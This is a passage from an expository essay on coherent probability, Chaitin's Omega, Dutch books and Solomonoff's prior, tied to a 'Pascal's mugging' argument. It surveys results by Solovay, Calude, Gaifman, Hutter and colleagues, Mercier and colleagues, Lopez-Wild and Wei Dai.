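It follows that no program beginning with 1 ever halts, so U's Omega is exactly half of V's and its first digit is 0. ZFC can't prove that the digit is 0, but anyone who trusts ZFC can work it out. Coherence relative to ZFC would allow an agent to give "the first digit is 1" any probability, but an agent confident in ZFC should give it a probability close to 0. The remaining digits are those of V's Omega shifted one place to the right, so knowing the first 40 digits of V's Omega gives the first 41 of U's.

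Calude (2002), in *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness*, extended the result to all Omegas. Every Omega is the halting probability of some universal machine for which ZFC can prove only the opening run of 1s, if there is one. Those digits are easy to prove by adding up the probabilities of programs that halt. Once the total reaches 1/2, the first digit must be 1, and once it reaches 3/4, the second must be 1 as well.

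### A fair coin for every digit

Suppose an agent treats the digits of Omega as fair coin flips. It gives each digit probability 1/2 of being 1, and each possible sequence of the first n digits probability 1/2^n. These probabilities are very easy to compute.

Suppose a gambler starts with a dollar and bets on the binary digits of Omega, which an oracle reveals in order. Before each digit, he may stake any part of his money on 0 or 1 at even odds, but he can't borrow. An algorithm chooses his bets from the digits revealed so far. Barmpalias describes algorithmic randomness as, among other things, unpredictability by strategies of this kind. Since Omega is algorithmically random, no algorithm can make the gambler's fortune grow without limit.

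The reason is that winning bets would compress the digits. At fair odds, the gambler can turn his dollar into $1,024 on at most one in 1,024 of the possible sequences of n digits. A program can list those sequences, and giving a sequence's position in the list takes about ten bits fewer than writing it out. If the gambler's fortune grew without limit, the saving would too, and eventually a program shorter than n − c bits could produce the first n digits.

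This also explains why a theory can't prove the values of infinitely many digits, even scattered ones. A gambler could list the theory's theorems until one gave the value of a digit still to come, bet nothing until that digit, and then bet all his money on it. He could repeat this forever, doubling his money each time.

A gambler who cannot win without limit can still win a lot. One who knows the 40 digits that Calude and Dinneen computed can double his dollar 40 times and finish with more than a trillion dollars. An agent should use any digits it knows and assign 1/2 to the others. But any given theory can prove the values of only finitely many digits, whereas the bookmaker who searched for mispriced halting claims could keep finding new ones forever.

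### Patterns that halting programs rule out

The coin-flip probabilities are still incoherent. Suppose we have run some programs and seen 10 and 110 halt, so Omega is at least 3/8. If its first two digits were 00, it would be at most 1/4. Peano arithmetic can prove that the two programs halt, so it refutes "the first two digits are 00", and the coherent probability of that pattern is 0. The agent gives it 1/4, so a bookmaker can sell the agent a ticket on 00 for 25 cents that will never pay.

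He can also win with bets on single digits. Starting with $3, he bets $1 that the first digit is 1. If he wins, he has $4. If he loses, he has $2 left and bets all of it that the second digit is 1. That bet must win because 00 is impossible, so he again ends up with $4.

This is consistent with the randomness of Omega because the profit is bounded. If a gambler knows only that Omega is at least t, he can guarantee multiplying his money by at most 1/(1 − t). That factor is 1.6 when t is 3/8, and because t never exceeds Omega, the factor never exceeds 1/(1 − Omega). The Omegas of Calude and Dinneen are both about 0.063, so a gambler who only runs programs can guarantee a profit of no more than 7%.

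The same incoherence arises for every Omega, including the one that Solovay constructed. If some k-bit program halts, Omega is at least 1/2^k, so its first k digits can't all be 0, yet the coin-flip assignment gives that pattern a probability of 1/2^k. ZFC refutes some combinations of digits of U's Omega, even though it can't settle any individual digit.

An agent that knows Omega is at least 3/8 could spread its probability evenly over the numbers from 3/8 to 1. The probability that the first binary digit is 1 would then be (1/2)/(5/8), or 4/5. The agent would have to raise this probability whenever another program halted, because running programs only rules out low values of Omega. To rule out high values, it would need proofs that some programs never halt. If Omega were 0.4, the first binary digit would be 0, but the agent's probability that it is 1 would rise towards 5/6.

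Alternatively, the agent could keep 1/2 for each of the first two digits by giving probability 1/2 to the pattern 01 and 1/2 to the pattern 10. So the halting programs here rule out the assumption that the digits are independent, but they don't yet rule out a probability of 1/2 for either digit. Neither repair can be extended to halting claims while staying both computable and coherent, because of the diagonal program in the previous section.

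### Does a distant digit mean anything?

In a LessWrong thread on Dutch books, one commenter dismissed Omega as metaphysics and held that the claim that its kth digit is 0 means nothing once k is big enough "to include a procedure to compute Chaitin's number". Taken literally, no k is big enough, since there is no such procedure. Another commenter replied that Omega is well defined and quite tame compared with the objects some set theorists study.

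The second commenter is right, and Solovay shows how to write the claim in the language of Peano arithmetic. "Digit i of Omega is k" is true if, however long we have been running programs, there is a later stage at which digit i of the running total is k. Each running total is a fraction that we can calculate in a finite time, and its digits may change as programs halt. If the total goes from 0 to 1/4, 1/2 and then 3/4, its second binary digit goes from 0 to 1, 0 and then 1. But the total never falls, so the second digit can change at most three times and the ith at most 2^i − 1 times. Each digit therefore has a final value, even if nobody can tell when it has been reached.

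The conjecture that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2 has the same logical form, because it means that however far we count, there is always another pair further on. Someone could consistently reject all statements of this form as meaningless, but they would have to reject much of ordinary number theory along with claims about Omega's digits.

Whether ZFC can settle a digit of Omega can depend on how we describe the number. Calude and Dinneen computed the first 40 digits of one Omega, but by Calude's result, the same number is also the halting probability of another machine, for which ZFC can't settle any digits. This is a problem for a more moderate critic, who might say that a digit has no meaning if our best theory can't settle it. The critic would have to say that a question about the 32nd digit is meaningful under only one of these descriptions. In Solovay's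 example, the critic would also have to call "the first digit is 0" meaningless even though we can infer it from the soundness of ZFC.

### Bets that nobody can settle

The value of a bet on such a digit is harder to determine. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the thousandth digit of some Omega is 1. Running programs can confirm a digit only if it and every digit before it are 1s. Any digit after the first 0 in the running total might still change. If no proof determines the thousandth digit either, the bet is never settled.

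An agent that cares only about money should pay nothing for this ticket, and nothing for the opposite ticket, which pays if the digit is 0. Its two prices then add up to 0, not 1. It can't lose money by refusing to buy either ticket, so the threat of a Dutch book gives it no reason to change its prices. Both prices are 0 because the agent doesn't expect to be paid, so we can't infer from them how likely it thinks a 1 is.

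One way to keep the link between bets and probabilities is to ask what price the agent would consider fair if an oracle were going to settle the bet. Exactly one of the two tickets would then pay, so their prices should add up to a dollar. The gambler's game above already relied on an oracle. But the argument for coherence is then about which bets the agent would consider fair in an imaginary situation, rather than about money it could actually lose.

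If the agent could set separate buying and selling prices, as a comment under *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* also suggests, it could offer to buy at 0 and sell at 1, taking no position on the digit. That is reasonable for someone who trades in tickets, but it doesn't help someone who needs an expected value, because those prices allow every probability from 0 to 1.

Some combinations of digits can be settled even if no single digit can. The ticket on 00 becomes worthless as soon as the running total reaches 1/4, and the bookmaker keeps his 25 cents without needing an oracle. A threat that depends on a digit differs from a bet because the deaths either happen or don't, whether or not anyone can check the digit. But the mugger would need a way to find digits that no algorithm can compute in order to carry out such a threat reliably for every digit he might name.

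## Do coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic exist, even if no algorithm computes them?

Coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic do exist. The simplest example gives probability 1 to every true statement of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true of the natural numbers, so every theorem gets 1. If the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, then at most one of them is true, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, as the addition rule requires. An agent that bet according to these probabilities would never lose money on a bet about arithmetic. It would assign the correct probability, 0 or 1, to every statement about a digit of a given Omega.

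This example shows that a coherent assignment exists, but it describes an agent that knows everything and so has no use for probabilities. The more interesting questions are which coherent assignments leave some statements uncertain, and how far each kind is from being computable.

### Spreading probability over models

Coherent doubt about arithmetic is possible because Peano arithmetic has models other than the natural numbers. The program Q searches Peano arithmetic for a proof of 0 = 1. The axioms cannot refute "Q halts", so adding that statement to them creates no contradiction, and the enlarged theory has a model. In that model, some element encodes a finished run of Q. It cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other number reachable by counting, because Peano arithmetic proves that each of those numbers encodes no such run. The model therefore contains the ordinary numbers plus further elements,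 called nonstandard numbers, that come after all of them.

An agent can put 0.9 of its probability on the ordinary numbers and 0.1 on this model. It then gives "Q halts" probability 0.1 and still gives every theorem probability 1, since theorems are true in both.

Every coherent assignment comes from some such spread of probability over models, by a theorem that Yuan credits to Gaifman. Gaifman's work on the subject began with *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (Gaifman, 1964). Gaifman and Snir (1982) call the models "worlds" and match each statement with the set of worlds in which it is true. Conversely, any spread over worlds gives a coherent assignment. A theorem is true in every world, so it gets probability 1. Two incompatible statements are true in sets that don't overlap, so the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities.

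Conversely, given a coherent assignment P, we let the weight of the set of models in which A is true be P(A). Two statements that are true in exactly the same models are provably equivalent, so they have the same probability, and each set gets only one weight. For any finite number of sets that don't overlap, the weights add up to the weight of their union. But standard probability theory requires countable additivity, which extends this rule to countably infinite collections of such sets.

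Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that countable additivity needs no extra assumption. If each statement in an infinite sequence implies the one before, and no model makes all of them true, then together they imply a contradiction. A proof of that contradiction is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the statements. The last one it uses implies the earlier ones, so it can be refuted on its own, and it and all later statements have probability 0. So whenever the sets of models that make such statements true shrink to the empty set, their weights shrink to 0, which is equivalent to countable additivity.

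The correspondence also shows that coherence protects an agent from losing money in every model on a finite set of bets, because at the agent's own prices the average profit over the models is exactly zero. The agent can still lose money in the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers. For example, an agent with probability 0.1 for "Q halts" will pay ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Q halts, even though anyone who trusts the consistency of Peano arithmetic knows in advance that Q never halts.

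### Building an assignment one statement at a time

Hutter and colleagues also describe coherent assignments with a tree. They list all statements in some order, start with a probability of 1, and divide it between the case where the first statement is true and the case where it is false. They then divide each part according to the second statement, and so on. Any shares are allowed, except that a branch whose statements contradict one another must get 0. They work in higher-order logic, where statements can be about all properties and functions as well as all individuals, but the same tree works for Peano arithmetic if every branch that contradicts the axioms also gets 0.

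The earlier rule, which gave 1/2 to every unsettled statement, failed on A ("Q never halts") and B (the same claim for a program that searches Peano arithmetic plus A for a contradiction). With equal shares, A gets 1/2, and "A and B" and "A and not B" get 1/4 each. If A is false, B must be false too, because a contradiction in Peano arithmetic is also a contradiction in the larger theory. "Not A and B" is therefore ruled out, so "not A and not B" gets the remaining 1/2. This gives B a probability of 1/4, and the bookmaker who made 50 cents on these statements can no longer do so.

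The tree doesn't provide an algorithm, because no algorithm can recognise every branch that is free of contradictions, even though a search will eventually find the contradiction in any branch that has one.

Hutter and colleagues wanted more than coherence, because many coherent assignments don't let an agent learn from evidence. Suppose an agent treats the colours of ravens as the previous section's agent treated the digits of Omega, giving each raven an independent probability of 1/2 of being black. After seeing a million black ravens, it still gives the next one a probability of 1/2 of being black. The probability that the first m ravens are all black is 1/2^m, so if there are infinitely many ravens, "all ravens are black" has probability 0, and no amount of evidence can raise it.

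Two properties prevent this. One is the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of "every raven is black" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n are black. The other requires a positive probability for every statement that has a "separating" model. Roughly, a model is separating if any two different functions that the language can name differ for some object that it can also name. This second property is named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen.

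With both properties, seeing more confirming instances raises the probability of a universal hypothesis towards 1. If "all ravens are black" has probability 0.1, the probability that the first n ravens are black falls towards 0.1 as n grows. When it has fallen to 0.125, an agent that has seen n black ravens gives the hypothesis probability 0.1/0.125 = 0.8, and this probability keeps rising towards 1 as the agent sees more black ravens. Hutter and colleagues prove that an assignment can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model if and only if it has both properties.

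Hutter and colleagues also construct such a probability assignment. They list the statements that have separating models, choose one such model for each, and give the ith model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on) add up to 1, and each statement on the list gets at least the weight of its own model. But nobody can carry this out, because no algorithm can produce the list. For this reason, they call the reasoning agent they sketch at the end "fictitious", and they leave open how to approximate it.

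A coherent agent cannot both give positive probability to every statement consistent with the axioms and satisfy the Gaifman condition, which treats 0, 1, 2 and so on as the only numbers. For each ordinary number n, Peano arithmetic refutes "n encodes a finished run of Q", so the agent gives each of these claims probability 0. The Gaifman condition then forces it to give "Q halts" probability 0 as well, even though that statement is consistent with the axioms.

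### Putnam's two demands

That choice determines how complex the probabilities have to be, which is the subject of the preprint by Mercier and colleagues. They start from Putnam's two demands on a logic of evidence, that its language be rich and its probabilities accessible. Putnam ultimately wanted a language that could formalise all of empirical science, and he thought of such a logic as a design for a machine that learns from data. Mercier and colleagues take the first demand to require at least the language of arithmetic. They measure the second by how complicated a formula must be to define the probabilities, with computability as the ideal.

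The first system they examine is Gaifman and Snir's. It adds empirical vocabulary, such as "it rains on day n", to the language of arithmetic. Its models may differ about the weather, but all of them contain the ordinary natural numbers and nothing else. The axioms are:

1. If A is true in every model, P(A) = 1.
2. If no model makes both A and B true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
3. P(there is an x such that F(x)) is the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)).

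Each arithmetical statement has the same truth value in all the models, so the first axiom gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. This is deliberate, since the agent is meant to be uncertain about the weather and to use arithmetic to express more complex claims.

However, no formula of arithmetic defines such an assignment. This follows from Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula True(x) holds of exactly the numbers that encode true statements. If such a formula existed, we could use self-reference, as we did for the diagonal program, to write a statement L equivalent to "the number that encodes L does not satisfy True". L would then be true if and only if it was not true.

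Suppose some formula defined the probabilities. It would specify, for each statement x and each n, a fraction g(x, n) within 1/2^n of P(x). The formula "for every n, g(x, n) is within 1/2^n of 1" would then hold of x exactly when P(x) = 1. The statements of pure arithmetic with probability 1 are exactly the true ones, so this formula would be the True(x) that Tarski ruled out.

Undefinability in arithmetic is a much stronger property than uncomputability. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem cannot solve the halting problem for machines with that oracle. If it also has an oracle for this second problem, there is a third that it cannot solve. A formula of arithmetic can define anything that a machine computes with finitely many of these oracles, so no such machine could compute the truth assignment, which is undefinable in arithmetic. The assignment still exists, and the language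 of set theory can define it.

Gaifman and Snir knew of this result, and responded by asking for definability only on a restricted class of empirical sentences.

### How "there exists" forces certainty

Mercier and colleagues attribute the problem to the third axiom, the Gaifman condition for statements that begin with "there is". They prove that this axiom follows from the first two if the only objects in every model are 0, 1, 2 and so on, because any object with a given property must then appear somewhere in that sequence.

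They then stop fixing the set of numbers and allow every model of Peano arithmetic, including those with nonstandard numbers. They keep only coherence and the Gaifman condition. True statements must still get probability 1 and false ones 0, which is proved by induction from simple statements to complex ones.

The first case is "program q halts", which means that some number encodes a finished run of q. If this is true, Peano arithmetic proves it, so its probability is 1. If it is false, the axioms refute each instance "n encodes a finished run of q", so every finite disjunction of instances has probability 0. The probability of "program q halts" is the limit of these probabilities, so it is also 0. The probability of "program q never halts" is 1 minus the probability that q halts, so it too equals the sentence's truth value.

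The next statements to consider have the form "there is a number x such that program q never halts on input x". If such a statement is true, some x makes it true, and the instance for that x already has probability 1. If it is false, every instance has probability 0, and so does any finite disjunction of them. The same argument then applies to statements with one more alternation of "there is" and "for every", and so on through all of arithmetic.

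An agent that accepts the Gaifman condition for arithmetic can't be uncertain about any arithmetical statement. One example is the conjecture that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. For each n, "there is a pair beyond n" is a claim that a certain search halts, so it gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The conjecture is that all these claims are true, so it must also get 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

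This makes the condition a poor requirement for anyone who is unsure about mathematics, even though it works well for claims about ravens. But without it, the agent from earlier can give probability 0.1 to "Q halts" and probability 0 to "Q halts within n steps" for every particular n. Oddly, it seems to think that Q might halt, but not after any number of steps one could name. This is consistent with countable additivity over models, because the agent assigns the 0.1 to a model in which Q halts after a nonstandard number of steps. In effect, the agent has some doubt about whether its axioms describe only the numbers it has in mind.

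### An assignment from a completion

Mercier and colleagues therefore replace truth with provability and require only coherence relative to Peano arithmetic. This is the standard the mugger's critic has in mind, and formulas of arithmetic can define probabilities that meet it.

Their construction uses a completion, a consistent extension of the axioms that settles every statement. It starts with the theorems of Peano arithmetic and goes through all statements in a fixed order, adding each one unless the statements accepted so far refute it, in which case it adds the negation. The resulting set is consistent and contains every statement or its negation. Assigning probability 1 to the statements in the set and 0 to the others is therefore coherent, and it puts all the probability on a single branch of the tree.

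An algorithm can approach this completion by accepting each statement until it finds a refutation. Its verdict on the first statement changes at most once. Its verdict on the second can change once while the first is accepted, once when the first is rejected and the search restarts, and once more after that, so it changes at most three times. The verdict on the nth statement changes at most 2^n − 1 times, which is also the bound for the nth digit of Omega. Each verdict therefore eventually becomes correct and stays correct, so the assignment is limit computable.

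A coherent assignment of this kind can give probability 1 to a false statement. If "Q halts" comes first on the list, the procedure accepts it, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute it. The agent then gives probability 1 to "Q halts", even though Q runs forever. Moving "Q never halts" to the top fixes this case, but there are infinitely many statements of the form "q never halts", and we can't put them all ahead of everything else.

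An agent that assigns only 0s and 1s also can't learn, since no evidence changes a probability of 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues deal with this by mixing several completions that start from different empirical facts. Suppose one completion, with weight 0.5, starts with rain on days 1 and 2, another, with weight 0.2, starts with rain on day 1 only, and a third, with weight 0.3, starts with no rain on either day. The probability of rain on day 2 is initially 0.5. After rain on day 1, it rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The mixture is coherent and limit computable, and the agent can update it by conditioning on evidence.

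### Why no algorithm does better

The diagonal program showed that every computable assignment goes badly wrong somewhere. Mercier and colleagues prove in a different way that no coherent assignment is computable, and their proof also shows how much information coherent probabilities contain.

If an algorithm computed a coherent assignment P, we could use it to trace a branch through the tree of statements. For the first statement, A, we would compute P(A) and P(not A) in parallel, more and more precisely, until one was definitely above 0. This must happen because they add up to 1. We would write down whichever statement passed this test first. If it was A, and B was the next statement on the list, we would do the same with "A and B" and "A and not B". One of these must also pass, because their probabilities add up to P(A), which is above 0. Mercier and colleagues call this a leftmost-path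 construction, after the branch it traces.

Every finite part of the resulting list has a positive probability. A coherent assignment gives 0 to anything the axioms refute, so no finite part of the list contradicts the axioms. Any contradiction would show up in some finite part, so the whole list is consistent. The list also settles every statement, so the algorithm has produced a completion of Peano arithmetic. This is impossible, because a completion separates the provable statements from the refutable ones, and no algorithm can do that.

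So anyone who could compute coherent probabilities could compute a completion. The converse also holds, because a completion is a coherent assignment of 0s and 1s. In principle, then, allowing intermediate probabilities makes the agent's task no easier than coherently assigning 0 or 1 to every statement.

### What the agent has at noon

An agent that has to act cannot rely on probabilities that are computable only in the limit. Suppose the agent uses the completion procedure and must decide by noon whether to bet that a certain program never halts. If that statement comes first on the list, the current guess is 1 as long as the agent has found no proof that the program halts. At noon, a guess of 1 means only that the agent hasn't found such a proof yet. The guess might change to 0 a second later, in a trillion years, or never.

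Mercier and colleagues compare this with procedures that approach a value from one side, as the running total for Omega does, so every guess is a bound on the value. Guesses at a limit computable probability may move in either direction, so we don't even learn whether the current guess is too high or too low.

Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that much of statistics also relies on long-run guarantees, but they point out that statisticians trust such methods when they know something about how fast the error shrinks. We have no such information here. If we could compute, for each statement, how long to wait before the guess was within a given distance of its final value, we could wait that long and use the guess at that point. The assignment would then be computable, which the leftmost-path argument rules out.

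Conditioning on evidence doesn't make the agent's later probabilities easier to compute either. The probability of A given B is P(A and B)/P(B). In general, we can only approach the numerator and denominator in the limit, so the same is true of the ratio.

### Less than a halting oracle

An oracle for the halting problem would be enough to produce coherent probabilities. With one, we could determine whether the search for a refutation ever succeeds, and so whether to accept a statement at each step of the completion procedure. But this is more than we need, because Peano arithmetic has completions that contain too little information to solve the halting problem. This follows from the low basis theorem, which the logicians Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare published in 1972.

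The proof aims to choose a completion that reveals as little information as possible. We go through, one by one, the programs that can look up, while running, whether a given statement belongs to the completion. For each program, we check whether any of the remaining completions would make it run forever. If so, we keep only those completions. If not, the program halts whichever remaining completion it consults. A halting oracle can decide which case holds, because if no remaining completion makes the program run forever, a finite search will establish that.

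Some completion remains after all these steps, and a halting oracle can decide which programs that use this completion will halt. If the completion could solve the halting problem by itself, a halting oracle could decide which programs with access to a halting oracle halt. Turing's diagonal argument, applied to machines with oracles, shows that this is impossible, so the completion can't solve the halting problem.

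A completion can settle every statement of the form "q halts" without revealing which programs halt, because it can be wrong about independent statements, as the completion above was about Q, and it doesn't indicate which statements those are. The problem of consistent guessing is easier than the halting problem for the same reason. An agent with coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic could therefore still be far from knowing the truth, even though no algorithm can compute those probabilities.

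### A separate result about sets of outcomes

Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, also proves a theorem about merely finitely additive probabilities, which add for any finite number of incompatible events but not always for infinitely many. This theorem is easy to mistake for one about statements.

The standard example is Bruno de Finetti's lottery, in which every natural number has the same chance of winning. That chance must be 0, because otherwise the probabilities of enough numbers would add up to more than 1. So every finite set of numbers has probability 0, and the set of all numbers has probability 1. De Finetti thought a theory of rational belief should allow such a lottery, and he rejected countable additivity because it rules the lottery out.

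Lopez-Wild argues that no machine could have these beliefs. The machine receives a set of numbers as an endless stream of facts about what the set contains and what contains it. After reading finitely many facts, it has to give a first estimate of the set's probability that is off by less than 1/2. Suppose the facts so far are that the set contains 1, 2, 3 and so on up to m. If it is the set of all numbers, the estimate has to be near 1. But if the next fact is that the set contains nothing above m + 1, the estimate has to be near 0. Whenever the machine answers, some continuation of the stream makes its estimate wrong. The general theorem covers any merely finitely additive measure on a countably generated algebra of sets, and Lopez-Wild concludes that the beliefs of a coherent, computable agent must be countably additive.

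The theorem depends on how the machine receives its sets. If we consider only finite sets and sets that leave out finitely many numbers, we can describe each with a finite text, such as "only 3 and 8" or "all except 3 and 8". The lottery's probabilities are then easy to compute, because the probability is 0 for "only" and 1 for "all except". Lopez-Wild defends the endless code as the natural one for sets in general, but an agent always receives a statement of arithmetic as a finite text.

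The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to the mugger's statements. Hutter and colleagues showed that a coherent assignment to statements always corresponds to a countably additive measure over models, so the kind of measure that Lopez-Wild rules out never arises there. Countable additivity doesn't make such an assignment computable, though. The algorithm still fails because it has to search for proofs, and that search would be just as hard if the agent never had to read an infinite input.

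Lopez-Wild holds that "ought" implies "can", so real agents need not meet a standard that no computable agent can meet. Lopez-Wild applies this principle to finite additivity. Applied to the theorem that Lopez-Wild later proved with Mercier and Spiegel, it implies that no real agent is obliged to have coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic. The critic of the mugging would then have to drop or weaken the premise that an agent's probabilities must respect every logical relation between statements.

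The philosopher Jennifer Carr, whose position Lopez-Wild discusses, defends the study of ideal standards that nobody can meet. Her approach is compatible with the premise. But an ideal agent has no computational limits, so the lack of an algorithm for producing coherent probabilities does not prevent it from having them.

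## What if a statement refers to the agent's own probabilities?

A mugger who knows how the agent assigns its probabilities can make statements about them. He might say that he is holding x prisoners, where x is the smallest number that the agent considers almost impossible. The agent can still assign that claim a coherent probability, though the example shows that no prior gives every simple hypothesis a reasonable chance. He might also say that he will carry out his threat only if the agent thinks he probably won't. If the agent knows its own probabilities exactly, it may have no coherent probability to assign to a claim like that.

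### A number that the prior neglects

Berry's paradox concerns phrases such as "the smallest positive integer not definable in fewer than twelve words". The phrase has eleven words, so any number it picked out would be definable in fewer than twelve words, contradicting the description.

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, used a similar phrase to argue that no prior is universal, where a universal prior gives a reasonable probability to everything with a short description. For any prior P, let x be the smallest number for which P(x) is below 1/3^^^3. This definition is a short description of x, so a universal prior should give x a higher probability than P does, which means P is not universal.

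For example, let P(n) = 1/2^(n+1), so 0 has probability 1/2, 1 has probability 1/4, and so on. If the threshold is one in a million, P(18) = 1/524,288 is too high and P(19) = 1/1,048,576 is low enough, so x is 19.

One in a million could be a reasonable probability for a number that takes a dozen words to describe, so Dai needs a much lower threshold. With a threshold of 1/3^^^3, x is about 1.6 times a tower of threes one layer shorter than 3^^^3. Suppose the description of x, including the definition of P, takes a million bits. If each bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability, x should get a probability of about 1/2^1,000,000, which is far more than 1/3^^^3.

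Dai's phrase avoids Berry's paradox because we fix P before using it to pick out x, so x exists and has a definite probability. P is also still coherent, since its probabilities add up to 1. The argument shows that P is unfair to some simple hypotheses, but the reply to the mugger requires a statement that has no probability, and the argument doesn't produce one.

### A rival for every prior

Abram Demski, an artificial intelligence researcher who took part in the same discussion, doubted that description length alone should determine a prior. He asked whether the argument could instead start from the requirement that a universal prior should dominate other priors. P dominates Q if, for some constant c above 0, P(x) is at least c × Q(x) for every x. If c is 1/1,000, for example, P gives every x at least a thousandth of the probability that Q gives it.

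Dai answered with a recipe for a prior P′ that P doesn't dominate. For each n, P′ gives probability 1/3^n to the smallest number that P gives less than 1/3^^^n. If the same number is picked more than once, it keeps the highest of these probabilities. The probabilities of the chosen numbers sum to at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. P′ gives every other number its probability under P, multiplied by a constant that makes the total 1.

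The same thing happens on a smaller scale if we use P(n) = 1/2^(n+1) again and replace Dai's thresholds with powers of 1/1,000:

| Threshold | Number chosen | Probability under P | Probability under P′ | P′ divided by P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 9 | 1/1,024 | 1/3 | about 341 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 19 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/9 | about 117,000 |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | 29 | 1/1,073,741,824 | 1/27 | about 40 million |

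The ratio in the last column grows without limit, so no constant c works. P′ isn't universal either, because applying the same method to P′ produces another probability assignment whose ratio to P′ also grows without limit.

### What Solomonoff's prior dominates

Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known candidate for a universal prior in 1964, for predicting a stream of bits. It uses a universal machine that reads coin flips as its program, as in the definition of Omega, but this machine prints bits as it runs, perhaps forever. Solomonoff's prior M gives a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x. If a program of k bits prints 010101… forever, the coin flips produce that program with probability 1/2^k, so M gives every opening stretch of this sequence a probability of at least 1/2^k.

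M dominates every computable distribution Q. Some program computes Q and then uses further coin flips to sample a sequence from it. If this program has k bits, the machine runs it with probability 1/2^k, and its output then begins with x with probability Q(x). So M(x) is at least Q(x)/2^k for every x.

Dai's recipe also shows why M cannot be computable. Each number n can be written as n ones followed by a zero. If an algorithm could compute M, a second algorithm could search for a number to which M gives a probability below 1/1,000, then a new one below 1/1,000,000, and so on. The second algorithm could give these numbers probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. M would not dominate the resulting computable distribution, but M dominates every computable distribution, so no algorithm can compute M. We can only approach M from below, as with Omega.

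M doesn't dominate every uncomputable probability assignment. For example, *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor's limiting probabilities dominate M, and that M doesn't dominate them.

### Yudkowsky's defence

Yudkowsky replied to Dai that Solomonoff's prior is meant to do as well as any computable way of reasoning about the universe, not to assume that the universe is computable. A physicist may believe in uncomputable laws of nature, but if the physicist's reasoning is a computation, the prior already gives that reasoning some weight.

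We can make this precise by scoring predictions. A forecaster loses one bit for giving probability 1/2 to what happens, two bits for giving it 1/4, and so on. Since M(x) is at least Q(x)/2^k, a forecaster who uses M loses at most k bits more than one who uses Q, however long the sequence is and whatever produces it.

This defence gives up universality in Dai's sense, since it compares M only with computable forecasters. It also does not single out M. Demski pointed out that other uncomputable distributions dominate M, so they too are guaranteed to match every computable forecaster to within a fixed number of bits.

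Dai returned to the argument in a later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. A commenter there objected that Solomonoff's method wouldn't count the phrase "the smallest number for which M(x) is below 1/3^^^3" as a description, because nobody can compute x from it. Dai agreed, but thought that a correct version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, should count it. He argued that we can't rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us.

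He had already described a similar case in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). Aliens offer to sell us black boxes that each answer one question per hour about the halting problem. Our scientists test a free sample and find nothing wrong with it. M gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that the box would be right about every program, because no program prints that infinite sequence of answers. Dai's intuition is that such devices deserve a small positive probability.

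Another commenter suggested the opposite, that x may deserve its low probability despite its short description. The disagreement is about how seriously to take uncomputable physics, which the mathematics doesn't settle. A mugger who claims "magic powers from outside the Matrix" raises the same question as the aliens.

### Bets on busy beavers

Dai also wanted to show that Solomonoff's prior could lead an agent to make bad decisions. He first imagined a being that uses an oracle to work out which bit the agent will predict next, then makes the next bit the opposite. The agent is wrong every time, while someone who always predicts 0 is right whenever the agent predicts 1, which happens infinitely often.

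Yudkowsky thought this was unfair. He expected the agent's probabilities to approach 1/2, in which case its total score would be only finitely worse than the score from treating the bits as fair coin flips. He asked for an example without an adversary cleverer than the agent.

Dai's next examples used the busy beaver function, BB. On one standard definition, BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes before it halts, starting from a blank tape. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, and its states are roughly the lines of its program. BB(5) is 47,176,870. No algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could solve the halting problem for these machines by running each one for BB(n) steps, because any machine still running after that would never halt. For the same reason, BB eventually outgrows every computable function.

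Suppose a gambler believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and that guessing 0 correctly pays BB(101) dollars. The expected value of guessing 0 is BB(101)/BB(100) dollars. He can't calculate that number, but he can prove that it is more than 1, because adding a state always allows some machine to run for longer. So if a correct guess of 1 pays only a dollar, he should guess 0.

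Demski suggested that the gambler's probabilities are incompletely specified, since the gambler's logic can prove only some facts about them. He found it hard to see how such an agent would act without a specific value for the utility. Dai replied that the agent doesn't need one if it can prove that one option has a higher expected utility than another. Dai's point matters for the reply to the mugger because it means that an agent can sometimes act rationally on an expected value it can't compute. But Dai acknowledged that for some pairs of options, the agent can't prove which has the higher expected utility, and he had no theory of how to choose in those cases.

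He later came up with a game that needs no adversary. The sequence consists of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, and so on, with the number in brackets doubling each time. The player bets on one bit per round. A bet on 0 pays a dollar if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 1/2^100 of a dollar whatever the bit is.

After the first few runs, a person does best by always betting on 1. Betting on 0 until the next zero appears would earn a dollar, but the runs soon become so long that betting on 1 throughout earns far more. An agent that uses Solomonoff's prior sometimes bets on 0 instead, because it gives a probability of more than 1/2^100 to a zero at places that are easy to describe in terms of the runs so far, such as twice the last busy beaver value. It keeps losing these bets because later busy beaver values have no such short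 descriptions. Each mistake costs only 1/2^100 of a dollar, but the mistakes never stop, so the total loss grows without limit.

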